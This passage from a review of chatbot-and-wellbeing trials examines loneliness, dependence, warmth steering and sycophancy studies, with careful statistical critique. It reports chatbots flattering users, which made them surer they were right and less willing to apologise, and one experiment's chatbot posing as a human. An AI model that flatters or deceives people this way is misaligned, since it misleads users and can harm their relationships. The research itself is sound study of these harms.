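Chance may also have played a part. The trial compared two kinds of voice with text, and two kinds of topic with open-ended conversation, on four outcomes, which makes 16 comparisons. Testing whether each difference changes with use adds another 16. If nothing had any effect, one or two of the 32 would still be expected to pass the usual threshold for significance. The effects were small, too. The largest of those interactions between topic and use was for socializing, with a coefficient of 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 5.

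It is reasonable to prefer the revised account, because it relies on the plain comparison of assigned groups, which randomization protects from confounding. But a non-significant result may only mean that the trial was too small. With 327 people in each mode, a comparison of final loneliness scores between two modes would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.22 SD. Adjusting for starting scores allows the test to detect smaller differences, because people's loneliness changed little. In one of the March regressions, the coefficient on starting loneliness was 0.877, so a person who began one point lonelier than another ended, on average, 0.88 points lonelier. If the final scores were about as spread out as the first ones, the adjusted comparison could reliably detect a difference of about 0.1 SD, or 0.08 points on the 1-to-4 scale.

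The revised result is therefore fairly good evidence that using voice instead of text for about five minutes a day over four weeks does not change loneliness by much more than 0.1 SD. It is weaker evidence about particular combinations, such as personal topics with the engaging voice, which a companion app would presumably offer. A comparison between two groups of 109 would miss a true difference of 0.1 SD about two times in three.

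### What heavier use went with

The March version includes estimates of how each outcome varied with average daily use. Fang and colleagues standardized the minutes before the analysis, so the coefficients show the difference associated with one standard deviation more daily use, not one more minute.

| Outcome | Scale | Average first score | Difference per SD of daily use | As a share of the scale's range |
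|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loneliness | 1 to 4 | 2.22 | +0.03 | 1% |
| Socializing with people | 0 to 5 | 3.23 | −0.05 | 1% |
| Emotional dependence | 1 to 5 | 1.45 (after a week) | +0.10 | 2.5% |
| Problematic use | 1 to 5 | 1.20 (after a week) | +0.04 | 1% |

If the loneliness coefficient were per minute rather than per SD of daily use, ten extra minutes a day would be associated with 0.30 more loneliness, which is 0.39 SD and close to a medium effect. With a coefficient per SD, and an SD of, say, three minutes, the same ten minutes would be associated with only 0.10 more, or 0.13 SD.

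Participants who used the chatbot one SD more scored 0.03 points higher on loneliness on average, which is 0.04 SD. Over the eight questions, this adds up to a quarter of a point, as if one person in four had moved one answer by one step. The difference in socializing adds up to 0.3 of a point over six questions. The difference in problematic use is a similar number of points, but it amounts to 0.11 SD because nearly everyone scored close to the minimum. The revised abstract reports consistently worse outcomes among people who used the chatbot more, but doesn't give the sizes of the differences.

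A positive coefficient for loneliness means that heavy users finished lonelier than lighter users who had started with the same score, not necessarily that they became lonelier. Participants as a whole finished very slightly less lonely than they began, so some heavy users may also have become less lonely, but by a smaller amount.

### Why the minutes cannot settle it

The trial randomly assigned the mode and the topic, but participants chose how long to talk beyond the five minutes. The coefficients in the table are therefore correlations, and they are as vulnerable to self-selection as the same figures from a survey. The trial does improve on most surveys by measuring people before as well as after.

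How far does the first measurement help? Let $Y_1$ be a person's loneliness at the start, $Y_2$ their loneliness at the end and $M$ their standardized daily minutes. The March analysis estimates

$$Y_2 = a + bY_1 + cM$$

where $c$ is the 0.03 in the table. One might think it better to study how much each person changed. But subtracting $Y_1$ from both sides gives

$$Y_2 - Y_1 = a + (b-1)Y_1 + cM$$

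and $c$ is the same. An analysis of change that still adjusts for the starting score would give exactly the same answer about minutes.

The adjustment would be complete if the questionnaire measured loneliness perfectly and nothing else set heavy users apart. It does not measure perfectly, since people answer a little differently from day to day. Some of the difference between lonely and less lonely people therefore survives the adjustment, and shows up as an apparent effect of whatever lonely people do more of. The size of this leak can be estimated. Suppose that ChatGPT had no effect, that nobody's true loneliness changed, and that people with one SD more use had been lonelier by $g$ points from the start. The analysis would still report

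$$c = g(1 - b) = g(1 - 0.877) \approx 0.12g$$

To produce the observed 0.03, $g$ would have to be about 0.24 of a point. That implies a correlation of about 0.3 between starting loneliness and use, which is high for people who were mostly doing a paid task. Imprecise questionnaires could explain part of the loneliness result, but probably not all of it.

Events during the month, such as a breakup or an illness, are harder to rule out because they happen after the starting scores are recorded.

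Emotional dependence may be a cause of longer use as well as a result of it. A person who becomes attached to the chatbot in the second week will probably talk to it for longer in the third and fourth. Dependence has the largest coefficient in the table, at 0.10, but one would expect this whether longer use fosters attachment or attachment leads to longer use.

The four results come from the same people, so they aren't four separate pieces of evidence. A bad month would push all four scores in the same direction. Their agreement makes it unlikely that the pattern is a quirk of one questionnaire, but it is only weak evidence that ChatGPT is the cause. To test that, researchers would also have to randomly assign how long people use ChatGPT, for example five minutes a day for one group and thirty for another.

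If heavy use were harmful, it would produce a correlation like this one, since some of the time people spend with a chatbot may come from time with other people. But participants averaged only five minutes a day, so chatting could have displaced very little. It is easier to believe that loneliness led people to chat for an extra ten minutes than that the extra chatting made them lonely for a month.

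### Other limits of the trial

Everyone in the trial used ChatGPT, so the small average fall in loneliness may be unrelated to using ChatGPT. The season could explain the fall. People who join a study in a bad month also tend to feel somewhat better a month later whatever they do, and people may answer a questionnaire differently the second time they see it.

Dropout is a serious concern, since 981 people finished the trial but 61% of those who enrolled did not. In the four-week trial by Kirk and colleagues, 11 to 13% did not finish. If people irritated by the neutral voice dropped out while similar people assigned to text stayed, that could explain the revised finding of no difference between conditions. The trial also probably missed many people whose lives were in turmoil, because finishing it meant doing a small daily task for a month for $100.

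Without the payment, many participants would presumably not have talked to a chatbot every day, and some would have stopped after a week. The trial therefore estimates the effect of giving people in general a daily conversation, not the effect on people who seek one out. If a chatbot helps people who want company and does nothing for everyone else, averaging over everyone will make the benefit look small, and the same applies to harm.

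The results for dependence and problematic use may rest on a few people, because hardly anyone scored far above the minimum. One person averaged nearly 28 minutes a day, compared with an overall average of 5.32, and people that far from the average affect a regression slope more than those near it. If two or three of them also became very attached, they could account for much of the coefficient for dependence. Because the first measurement came late, the coefficient reflects only what developed after the first week and may miss some of the effect.

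The trial's limits are not evidence that ChatGPT is safe. Four weeks of use at five minutes a day is too little to reveal slow changes, such as a habit of turning to the chatbot before turning to a friend, and the trial was not designed to find the small minority who might be badly affected. It therefore cannot show whether ChatGPT leaves people better or worse off.

### The headlines and the researchers' cautions

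Most of the coverage appeared within days of the March version and focused on the correlation with use. Fortune (2025) opened by claiming that ChatGPT "might be making its most loyal users lonelier", though it later called the finding a link and quoted the researchers' word, "correlated". These users were participants who used ChatGPT somewhat more than the daily minimum they were paid to complete, so "most loyal" is also an exaggeration.

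The MIT Media Lab's website lists other coverage with similar titles. One article is headlined *ChatGPT may be making us lonelier*, but according to its opening paragraph, the chatbot might be the cause, or lonely people might be more likely to seek an emotional bond with it. Another, *Study finds extensive AI chatbot use can deepen feelings of loneliness*, introduces an interview with Cathy Fang, the paper's first author, on the American radio programme Marketplace. Asked whether chatbots relieve loneliness or worsen isolation, Fang said it was complicated so far.

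The causal reading in the newspapers also appears in the March paper. In the discussion section, Fang and colleagues wrote that "extended daily interactions with AI chatbots can reinforce negative psychosocial outcomes", which is a causal claim. They were more careful elsewhere, writing in the abstract that higher use "correlated" with worse outcomes and calling for more research into whether chatbots can deal with emotional subjects without fostering dependence or replacing human relationships.

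The revised abstract is more cautious about the link between heavier use and worse outcomes. Fang and colleagues now write that people who "voluntarily" used the chatbot more had worse outcomes, which makes clear that participants chose how much to use it. They also report that people who trusted the chatbot more, or felt more drawn to it socially, had higher dependence and problematic use. Trust and attraction were not randomly assigned either, so trust may lead to dependence, or dependence to trust.

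## Trials that vary how the assistant behaves

Fang and colleagues varied how people talked to ChatGPT and what they talked about, but kept the underlying model the same. Developers more often have to choose between two versions of a model, one of which may be friendlier or more agreeable. Two research teams have tested such choices by randomly assigning people to versions that behave differently and following them for several weeks. Kirk and colleagues varied how much the model behaved like a friend. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, varied how readily it agreed with people.

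### A dial for friendliness

Kirk and colleagues ran their trial between April and June 2025 with Llama-3.1-70B, a model that anyone can download and alter. They varied its friendliness with a steering vector, which changes the model's calculations directly. A written instruction can also make a chatbot friendlier, but users can get the chatbot to ignore it, and it is hard to write an instruction for exactly half as much friendliness.

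A language model represents each piece of text as a long list of numbers and updates that list through a series of layers before it picks the next word. Some directions in this space of numbers correspond to recognizable qualities of the writing, such as warmth. A steering vector $v$ is a list of numbers that points in one such direction. The researchers added a multiple of it at layer 31:

$$h' = h + \lambda v$$

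Here $h$ is the original list, $h'$ is the list that the later layers receive, and $\lambda$ is the dose. The trial used doses of −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1. A dose of zero leaves Llama unchanged, positive doses make it warmer and more sociable, and negative doses make it more formal and distant.

To find $v$, the researchers had three language models write pairs of replies to the same message. One reply in each pair was relationship-seeking, with humour, expressions of emotion, claims of personal experiences and an interest in getting closer to the user. The other was businesslike. An algorithm then searched for the vector that made Llama more likely to write relationship-seeking replies when added and businesslike ones when subtracted.

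In a preliminary test with 297 people, perceived friendliness rose linearly with the dose, while the answers stayed about as coherent. The researchers also simulated users who asked the chatbot halfway through a conversation to talk like a close friend or act more like a tool. Models that relied on written instructions drifted by about four points on a ten-point scale, and the steered model drifted by less than a quarter of a point. Ordinary Llama drifted too, so the main comparisons were between the two warm versions and the two cold ones.

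Real assistants fall within the range of doses in the trial. Kirk and colleagues scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025. The median 2025 model was about as relationship-seeking as Llama at a dose of 0.27, roughly halfway between the ordinary version and the milder of the warm versions.

Raising the dose also made the model more sycophantic. Its score on a standard sycophancy test rose from 37% at a dose of −1.5 to 89% at a dose of 1.5, a slightly wider range of doses than the trial used. Other methods of making models warmer have similar side effects. *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2026) reports that training five models to give warmer answers raised their error rates on consequential tasks by 10 to 30 percentage points. The trial therefore cannot separate the effects of warmth from those of sycophancy,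 though a company that made its assistant friendlier would probably increase both as well.

### Liking and wanting

Addiction researchers distinguish liking something (the pleasure it gives) from wanting it (the drive to seek it out). The two usually go together, but they can separate, as in a smoker who no longer enjoys cigarettes but still craves them. Kirk and colleagues designed their trial to test whether repeated conversations with a friendly chatbot could separate them in ordinary people.

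The participants were British adults recruited through Prolific, a website for paid research, and paid £12 an hour. Of the 2,028 who signed up, 1,996 had at least one conversation, so each of the five versions of the chatbot had about 400 users. Participants talked to their version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They were also randomly assigned to discuss personal and emotional subjects or to debate British policy, and to use a chatbot that either could or could not remember earlier conversations. After each conversation, they rated from 0 to 100 how likeable, engaging and helpful the chatbot was. Every Friday they rated their agreement with a statement that they felt sad the week's conversations were over.

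The table shows how people who used the warm versions differed from people who used the cold ones. The 95% confidence interval is the range of true differences that fit the data reasonably well.

| Measure | Warm minus cold | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Likeable, average over the month | +7.40 points | 5.35 to 9.45 |
| Engaging, average over the month | +5.44 points | 3.42 to 7.46 |
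| Helpful, average over the month | +0.22 points | −1.85 to 2.29 |
| Sad that the week's conversations were over | +6.04 points | Above zero (p < 0.001) |
| Likely to seek AI companionship in future | +5.83 points | 3.20 to 8.46 |
| Emotional health at the end | 0.00 SD | −0.05 to 0.05 |
| Social health at the end | +0.04 SD | −0.02 to 0.10 |

People rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones after the first conversation, but only 4 points more engaging by the twentieth. Ratings of the warm versions fell by 0.17 points per session while ratings of the cold versions rose by 0.19, so the rise accounts for slightly more than half of the narrowing. Helpfulness ratings hardly differed between versions, and the researchers found no significant change in that difference over the month.

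Each participant used only one version, so the lead may have shrunk because people changed what they compared it with. They may rate their first conversation against other chatbots they have used, and later ones against what they have come to expect from this one. Ratings of any two versions would then converge even if people's enjoyment did not. The trial could have tested this by letting everyone try both versions at the end.

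Ratings of how much people liked the assistant peaked at a warmth dose of 0.5 and were lower at a dose of 1. Measures of attachment followed a similar curve. The researchers compare this with the "uncanny valley", the discomfort people feel at robots that look almost human.

People on the warm versions were 6 points sadder when the week's conversations ended. Sadness also rose by an average of about 1.9 points a week across all versions, mostly in the last week, when people were about to lose the chatbot. They were also about to lose a paid task, which may have added to their sadness. Neither loss explains the difference between the warm and cold versions, because everyone faced the same ending and the same pay.

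Sadness may not be a good measure of wanting, since someone can be sad that a holiday is over without feeling compelled to book another. What people do is better evidence, and the trial tested this once. After the last session, the researchers told people that the servers would shut down and let them either say goodbye to the chatbot in their own time or finish immediately. Forty-four per cent said goodbye, and they had reported much more sadness than the others (66 points against 36). But the warm and cold groups did not differ significantly in how often they said goodbye, because people with the coldest version also did so fairly often.

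The rise in people's intention to seek AI companionship is closer to evidence of wanting, although it is still a prediction about themselves. It appeared only with repeated conversations. A month after a single conversation, people who had talked to a warm version were no more likely than the others to want AI companionship.

### What a month of warmth did to people's health

Kirk and colleagues gave participants the PHQ-4, the WHO-5, and the UCLA and Lubben scales before and after the month, and combined the answers into an emotional health score and a social health score. The first mainly reflects wellbeing, anxiety and low mood, and the second reflects loneliness and contact with others. Neither score differed detectably between the warm and cold versions. For emotional health, the confidence interval excludes an average difference larger than 0.05 SD in either direction, so this finding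 of no difference is more precise than the ChatGPT trial's.

The zero difference is between warm and cold chatbots, so it could mean that both kinds helped people equally, harmed them equally or had no effect. The average could also be zero if some people got better and others got worse. Warm versions lifted people's mood during conversations by 2.5 points more than cold ones, but this benefit shrank over the month.

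To estimate the effect of a month with any of the chatbots, the researchers compared the month-long users with 1,506 people who had a single conversation. People who debated policy for a month ended with emotional health 0.09 SD better than the single-conversation group, while those who discussed personal matters for a month ended about the same, with a difference of 0.01 SD. Kirk and colleagues suggest that emotional conversations with AI may take up time people could have spent on something that did them more good. The interval they print for the 0.09 SD estimate, 0.08 to 0.25, is not centred on it, so at least one of these numbers is probably a misprint.

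The researchers recruited both groups from the same pool but did not randomly assign people to them. People who agree to talk to a chatbot on 20 weekdays may have more settled lives than people who agree to do it once, and adjusting for starting health removes only part of that difference. A small paid task every weekday might also improve people's mood, whatever the task is.

Participants in the month-long trial were randomly assigned conversation topics. People who discussed personal matters ended with emotional health 0.06 SD worse than people who debated policy, with an interval from 0.01 to 0.11. Assigning personal topics therefore probably caused slightly worse emotional health than assigning policy topics. Only the non-random comparison suggests that this difference was a missed benefit and not a harm. The trial also did not measure wellbeing in the weeks after people lost the chatbot,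 because the last questionnaires were in the final session.

### One extra case for every 23 people

The researchers then looked for people whose liking and wanting had diverged. For each participant, they fitted one line to the ratings of likeability and engagingness over the month and another to the four weekly ratings of sadness, then sorted people by whether each line sloped up or down.

| | Wanting rose | Wanting fell |
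|---|---|---|
| **Liking rose** | 45.2% | 13.8% |
| **Liking fell** | 23.0% | 18.1% |

Kirk and colleagues call the bottom-left group, who became sadder to stop while enjoying the chatbot less, the dependency profile. The profile was more common among people on the warm versions. For every 23 people who had a warm version instead of a cold one, there was one extra case. An epidemiologist would call 23 the "number needed to harm", and it is the inverse of the difference in risk:

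$$\text{number needed to harm} = \frac{1}{\text{risk with warm} - \text{risk with cold}}$$

One in 23 is a difference of 4.3 percentage points. Together with the reported odds ratio of 1.28, it implies that about 25% of people on the warm versions fitted the profile, compared with 21% on the cold ones. The difference was larger for people who discussed personal matters with a warm version, which is closest to using a companion chatbot. They had one extra case for every 11 people compared with those who debated policy with a cold version.

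The estimate of one extra case per 23 people is uncertain. The researchers tested only whether warmth made the profile more common, and obtained a p-value of 0.025. An ordinary 95% interval would therefore run from almost no extra cases to about one per 12 people.

The label is a bigger problem, because it depends only on the direction of the two lines. A woman whose liking slipped from 80 to 78 while her sadness rose from 10 to 13 gets the same dependency label as a man who came to dislike the chatbot and dreaded losing it. Sadness rose for more than two-thirds of participants, in part because the trial was about to end. Those participants got the label if they also liked the chatbot less over time, and people on the warm versions tended to, since their ratings started high and drifted down. Some of the extra cases may therefore be people for whom the novelty had worn off.

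The profile covers some of the distress in emotional dependence but not the feeling of needing the chatbot, and it does not cover problematic use. The estimate is therefore better read as evidence that warmth slightly raised the number of people whose sadness at stopping increased while their enjoyment declined, not as one extra addict for every 23 users. The researchers would have had to follow these people for longer to learn whether they were worse off.

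### Agreement in a single conversation

Because the warm versions were also more sycophantic, experiments that varied agreement alone help separate the effects of warmth and agreement. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports two, each with one short exposure to a chatbot's advice. In the more realistic one, 800 people discussed a past conflict from their own lives over eight rounds with a model set up either to affirm what they had done or not to.

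People who talked to the affirming model rated themselves as more in the right, by about one point on a seven-point scale, and were half a point less willing to repair the relationship, for example by apologizing. They still rated the model's answers 9% higher, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again. An exploratory analysis of the conversations suggests that one reason may be that the affirming model mentioned the other person and their point of view less often.

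The effects were larger in the other experiment, in which 804 people read an invented dilemma and a chatbot's reply. Willingness to repair the relationship fell by 28%, compared with 10% when people discussed their own conflicts. *Science* published a later version of the work in 2026, with 2,405 participants. The Decoder's *AI sycophancy makes people less likely to apologize* reported the fall as "up to 28%", which matches the experiment with invented dilemmas.

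Satisfaction and a plausible harm moved in opposite directions here within a few minutes. But Cheng and colleagues measured what people intended to do about the conflict, not whether they later apologized or whether the relationship suffered. The researchers chose invented dilemmas in which members of an online forum had judged the person to be in the wrong. Nobody judged who was wrong in the conflicts that people brought themselves, so some of the extra confidence may have been justified.

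The comparison also doesn't show which model caused the difference. In the experiment with invented dilemmas, the non-sycophantic reply sided with the forum and told people they were wrong. The difference could come from flattery making people surer of themselves or from criticism making them less sure. Ibrahim and colleagues avoided this problem by using a neutral chatbot that neither agreed nor disagreed. In one of their single-conversation studies, with 1,099 people, the sycophantic version did not make people blame the other person more, or consider that person's perspective less, than the neutral version did. Cheng and colleagues measured different outcomes, but the result suggests that some of the effect they found may have come from the critical replies.

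### Three weeks of agreement

Ibrahim and colleagues ran five main studies between January and April 2026, all with the November 2024 version of GPT-4o. The longest, with 1,364 American adults, lasted three weeks. The researchers randomly assigned people to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to no chatbot. The sycophantic chatbot had instructions to affirm people's views. The neutral chatbot wrote an ordinary reply and then removed any validating language from it. The challenging chatbot pointed out flaws in people's reasoning. All three had the same instructions about tone and format, so the trial separates agreement from warmth better than the steering vector does.

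People in the chatbot groups had 12 conversations, each with at least seven turns, about subjects they picked from a list of 16. The researchers wrote the list around questionable choices, such as ending a friendship, refusing to help someone or neglecting sleep. A chatbot that agrees too easily on these subjects could harm people, so a trial of everyday uses such as recipes and spreadsheets would probably find smaller effects.

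People felt more understood by the sycophantic chatbot than by the neutral one, found the conversations more helpful and felt better afterwards. They also felt increasingly understood over the three weeks, even though the chatbot kept no memory of earlier conversations. None of its advantages clearly disappeared, whereas the appeal of the warm versions of Llama faded.

Its users were less satisfied with their real-world social interactions, rating their satisfaction at 5.51 on a seven-point scale, compared with 5.70 for users of the neutral chatbot. The two groups spent about the same amount of time with other people. Both groups were fairly satisfied, and the 0.19 gap is equivalent to about one person in five answering one step lower.

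The researchers express the gap as 0.20 SD, where the SD is the spread between people's averages over the trial. That spread is usually smaller than the spread of answers on any single occasion, so the same difference would be somewhat smaller in SD units in a trial that measured satisfaction once at the end.

The researchers preregistered social satisfaction as an exploratory outcome, not as one of their four main outcomes. The sycophantic and neutral groups did not differ significantly on three of the main outcomes: how well people felt other humans understood them, how open they were to being wrong, and whether they rated themselves above average. The fourth was whether people preferred to take personal problems to the chatbot or to close friends and family. Users of the sycophantic chatbot still leaned towards people, but by 0.37 points less than users of the neutral one. Ibrahim and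 colleagues corrected for multiple comparisons between groups within each hypothesis, but not for the number of different outcomes. The finding on social satisfaction therefore needs to be tested in a trial that names social satisfaction as a main outcome in advance.

Their explanation is that effortless understanding from a chatbot raises the standard by which people judge their friends. In another of their studies, 592 people discussed a problem with either the sycophantic or the neutral chatbot. Those who talked to the sycophantic one expected to need slightly more effort (0.18 SD) to make a friend, partner or relative understand the problem. In the three-week trial, lower satisfaction went along with a smaller gap between how understood people felt by humans and by the chatbot, and this gap statistically accounted for 41% of the effect. But the trial did not randomly assign how understood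 people felt, so something else, such as a family quarrel, could have lowered both their satisfaction and how understood they felt by other people.

In the main text of their paper, Ibrahim and colleagues don't compare any of the three chatbot groups with the group that had no chatbot. For social satisfaction, the design seems to rule out that comparison, because participants rated it in surveys during the three weeks and the group with no chatbot took only the first and last surveys. Everyone answered the questions about intellectual humility, self-image and feeling understood by other people, so a comparison is possible there, but the one in the main text is between the sycophantic and neutral groups.

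This gap affects what the headline result means. If people without a chatbot would have rated their social lives at 5.70, the sycophantic chatbot lowered satisfaction by 0.19 and the neutral one had no effect. If they would have rated them at 5.51, the neutral chatbot raised satisfaction by 0.19 and the sycophantic one had no effect. The published figures are consistent with both cases, but the paper's title is accurate only in the first. The figures do support the narrower claim that the neutral chatbot left people slightly more satisfied than the sycophantic one.

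Dropout would complicate the missing comparison even if it were available. About 16% of people in the chatbot groups did not complete the study, compared with 10% of those without a chatbot. Ibrahim and colleagues report no significant difference in dropout across conditions, but their test result (chi-squared = 2.05, p = 0.36) matches a comparison of three groups, presumably the three with chatbots.

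### Choosing a version by first impressions

Developers often compare versions of an assistant by asking people to choose between them after a short exchange. Ibrahim and colleagues did this with 500 people, who each had three turns of conversation with the sycophantic, neutral and challenging chatbots, unlabelled and in random order. When asked which chatbot they would most want to keep talking to, 54.6% picked the sycophantic one, compared with the 33.3% expected by chance. These people were more likely than the others to say that it understood them best, but not that it gave the most useful advice.

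A developer who followed that vote would have launched the version whose users were less satisfied with their social lives in the three-week trial. However, the voters were not the people in that trial, who did not choose their version. The sycophantic chatbot might suit the 273 people who picked it. The researchers found that the effects on the main outcomes did not depend on people's social networks, agreeableness or earlier trust in AI advice. They do not report whether the effects depended on which chatbot people would have picked, which a developer offering a choice of personalities would need to know.

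The trial by Kirk and colleagues shows more directly how an early rating can mislead, because it collected the same ratings repeatedly over a month. Suppose a company would launch a friendlier version only if people rated it at least 5 points more engaging. Based on the trial's average trends, the warm versions would have met that requirement for about the first 17 conversations, but not after that. A test on the first day would have shown a lead of more than 10 points.

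Repeating the ratings for a month would have given a more accurate estimate of the lead, but the warm versions would still have been 4 points ahead, and their users would have been more interested in AI companionship. The lead came with no improvement in emotional health, so the early rating is a poor surrogate for that outcome. Helpfulness ratings were more dependable, since they were about equal across versions at the start and stayed that way. A developer who had asked only whether the chatbot helped would have correctly seen little difference between the versions.

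Both trials required people on every version of the chatbot to have the same number of conversations of about the same length, which limits what can be learned from them about harm. A more appealing version would probably do most of its damage by getting people to talk for longer or more often, at the expense of sleep or friends. Ibrahim and colleagues found no change in the time people spent with others, which is unsurprising when use is fixed. The result is weak evidence that people would still spend as much time with others if they could use the chatbot as much as they liked.

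The models are also older than those people now use. Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that Llama-3.1-70B was much smaller than the leading models of its day, and a more capable assistant might have appealed to people because it was useful, whatever its manner. Memory mostly made no difference in the Llama trial, but it consisted of written summaries of a few weeks of short conversations. It could have a stronger effect in an assistant that can draw on a year of conversations with someone and read their email.

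## Trials that compare a chatbot with a person, a diary or no chatbot

A trial that compares two chatbots can show which one leaves people better off, but not whether they would have done better with neither. Testing that requires a group that does something else, and the choice of activity can change the result. In an experiment by De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues (2024), 15 minutes with a chatbot eased loneliness a lot compared with sitting alone, perhaps a little compared with watching YouTube, and about as much as texting with a stranger. The *Journal of Consumer Research* later published the experiment with other studies of companion chatbots as *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2026).

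### Fifteen minutes with a chatbot, a stranger or YouTube

The researchers recruited people in April 2023 through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. They randomly assigned each person to spend 15 minutes texting with a chatbot, texting with another participant, watching YouTube, or sitting alone with no device or pet. The chatbot ran on text-davinci-003, an early OpenAI model, with instructions to be a creative and very talkative companion called Jessie. Before and after the 15 minutes, people rated how lonely they felt at that moment from 0 to 100, using three questions from the UCLA loneliness scale.

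Average loneliness in the chatbot group fell by 6.8 points, from 33.5 to 26.8. The table shows the size of the chatbot's apparent effect compared with each of the other groups.

| Other group's 15 minutes | Change in that group's loneliness | Chatbot's effect by comparison | In SDs, roughly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sitting alone | +4.9 | −11.7 | −0.43 |
| Watching YouTube | −3.1 | −3.7 | −0.14 |
| Texting with a stranger | −7.1 | +0.4 | +0.01 |

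Sitting alone made people lonelier, which accounts for about two-fifths of the chatbot's apparent effect in the first row. Few people spend a lonely evening without a phone or a television, so that row is weak evidence of what someone would lose without the chatbot. YouTube is a more realistic alternative. When the researchers asked 42 people beforehand what technology they used to cope with loneliness, social media and YouTube were the most common answers, and nobody mentioned a companion chatbot.

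Each group had only 37 to 58 people. Calculations from the published test statistics strongly support a difference between the chatbot and sitting alone, but they give the comparison with YouTube a margin of error of about 5 points either way. The data therefore don't show that the chatbot reduced loneliness more than YouTube did, although the abstract claims that it did. Loneliness fell significantly in the chatbot group and not quite significantly in the YouTube group, but these separate tests don't show that the two groups differed.

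The comparison with a stranger has a margin of error of about 7 points, so the stranger could have helped twice as much as the chatbot or hardly at all. The stranger was also an anonymous person doing the same paid task, so the result doesn't mean that a chatbot is as good as a friend.

In another group, the same chatbot posed as a human. Loneliness fell by 9.9 points among the 37% who believed it, and the researchers left out everyone else. This again allows self-selection, because the people who believed it may also have been the ones enjoying the conversation. The researchers also excluded 305 of their 601 recruits for failing a check on what the questions had asked, though the results were similar with them included.

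### A companion or a plain assistant

In May 2024, De Freitas and colleagues compared three chatbots running on OpenAI's GPT-4. The 1,381 participants talked for 15 minutes to a caring companion, a general assistant instructed to be formal and impersonal, or a limited program that helped only with grammar, arithmetic and unit conversion. Loneliness fell by 8.7 points with the companion and by 2.1 points with the assistant, and rose by 0.5 points with the limited program.

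The researchers put the companion's advantage over the limited program at 0.50 SD, using the SD of the changes in people's scores. That SD is smaller than the SD of loneliness between people, which most of the other trials use. Using the between-person SD, the companion's advantage is about 0.32 SD over the limited program and about 0.23 SD over the assistant.

Real general-purpose assistants probably fall somewhere between the companion and the impersonal assistant in this experiment. ChatGPT, for example, doesn't avoid personal conversation. People felt much more heard by the companion (71 out of 100) than by the impersonal assistant (25). The researchers' statistical analysis suggests that feeling heard explains much of the companion's advantage, though they did not randomly assign how heard people felt.

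People who answer the same questions about loneliness twice within 20 minutes may also guess what the researchers hope to see. De Freitas and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison with 713 people and asked about loneliness only afterwards. Users of the companion scored 11.3 points (0.40 SD) lower on loneliness than users of the limited program, so the effect doesn't depend on asking beforehand. Some participants may still have given the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

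### A week of conversations or a daily questionnaire

The longest of these experiments ran for seven days in April 2024. One group talked for 15 minutes a day to a GPT-4 companion that remembered earlier conversations. The control group only answered the three loneliness questions, which took about a minute and a half. The dropout rate was 23% in the chatbot group and 14% in the control group. De Freitas and colleagues got similar results when they included the dropouts, and when they matched the remaining participants by age and other characteristics.

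Chatbot users' loneliness fell during the conversation on each of the seven days, by an average of 5.9 points (0.20 SD). They were also less lonely afterwards than the control group, though the difference was statistically significant on only four days.

The chatbot users reported their loneliness minutes after a conversation, which complicates the comparison with the control group. Their loneliness before each conversation better indicates whether the previous day's relief had lasted. It averaged 36.6 over the week, while the control group averaged 35.1 on days two, three and five. Loneliness also fell in both groups, by about 0.9 points a day among chatbot users and 1.4 in the control group. The researchers suggest that people may have found the daily check-ins caring, which would apply to both groups.

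De Freitas likewise says on the Harvard Gazette podcast episode *When lonely hearts turn to AI* that the relief is temporary and that people don't start the next day less lonely. The experiment took no measurements between the end of one conversation and the start of the next. It shows that relief can recur daily for a week, and that it lasts at least a few minutes each time and probably less than a day.

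### Two weeks with a fellow student, a chatbot or a journal

A trial led by the University of British Columbia (UBC) tested whether daily relief accumulates. Li, Folk and colleagues published it in the *Journal of Experimental Social Psychology* as *Is a random human peer better than a highly supportive chatbot*. They recruited 296 university students in their first semester, when many have left old friends and not yet made new ones. For two weeks, each student texted daily with either a randomly chosen first-year student or a chatbot called Sam, or wrote one sentence a day in a journal. The researchers told Sam to listen, validate feelings and check in, as a caring friend would.

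According to UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026), only the students who texted another person were less lonely on day 15 than at the start. Students felt less negative after talking to the chatbot, Sam, than after writing in the journal, but Sam reduced loneliness no more than the journal did. 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot* reports that loneliness fell by around 9% in the group that texted a person. If the students began with an average of 2 on the 1-to-4 scale, that would be a fall of 0.18 points, or about 0.23 SD if their scores varied as much as those in the ChatGPT trial.

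With about 99 students in each group, the trial could reliably detect a difference between two groups of about 0.4 SD, or perhaps 0.2 after adjusting for starting scores. It could easily have missed a chatbot effect of 0.1 SD. According to the press release, one group improved and another did not, which is the same kind of evidence De Freitas and colleagues had for their YouTube claim. The result is good evidence that a supportive chatbot doesn't greatly change students' loneliness in two weeks, and weaker evidence that it has no effect.

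Li attributes the difference to people's need to give support as well as receive it. Sam expressed more empathy than the human partners did, but the students expressed more empathy to humans than to Sam. This fits that explanation, though the trial didn't vary how much support students could give.

A simpler explanation is that a student on the same campus can become a friend. Petrova (2026), in *Texting a stranger works better to fight loneliness*, reports that the pairs met briefly in the laboratory before they began, and that a third of the human group exchanged contact details at the end. The trial therefore compared a chatbot with a new acquaintance, and the texting itself may have produced the smaller part of the benefit.

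Comparing a chatbot with a person assumes that a person is available. The researchers found a willing partner for every student in that group, but a widower awake at two in the morning may have nobody to text. In *The human advantage we're not leveraging*, a commentary on the trial, Freeland Fisher writes that people make better companions than bots "only if we ask people to show up". A university deciding between a chatbot and a texting scheme should take the trial seriously, but for someone who has nobody to text, the journal is the closer comparison. Elizabeth Dunn, the study's senior author, says chatbots might still help more isolated people, such as some of the elderly. Most of these students weren't very lonely at the start, which also left less room for either kind of texting to help.

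### Three weeks with Replika or word games

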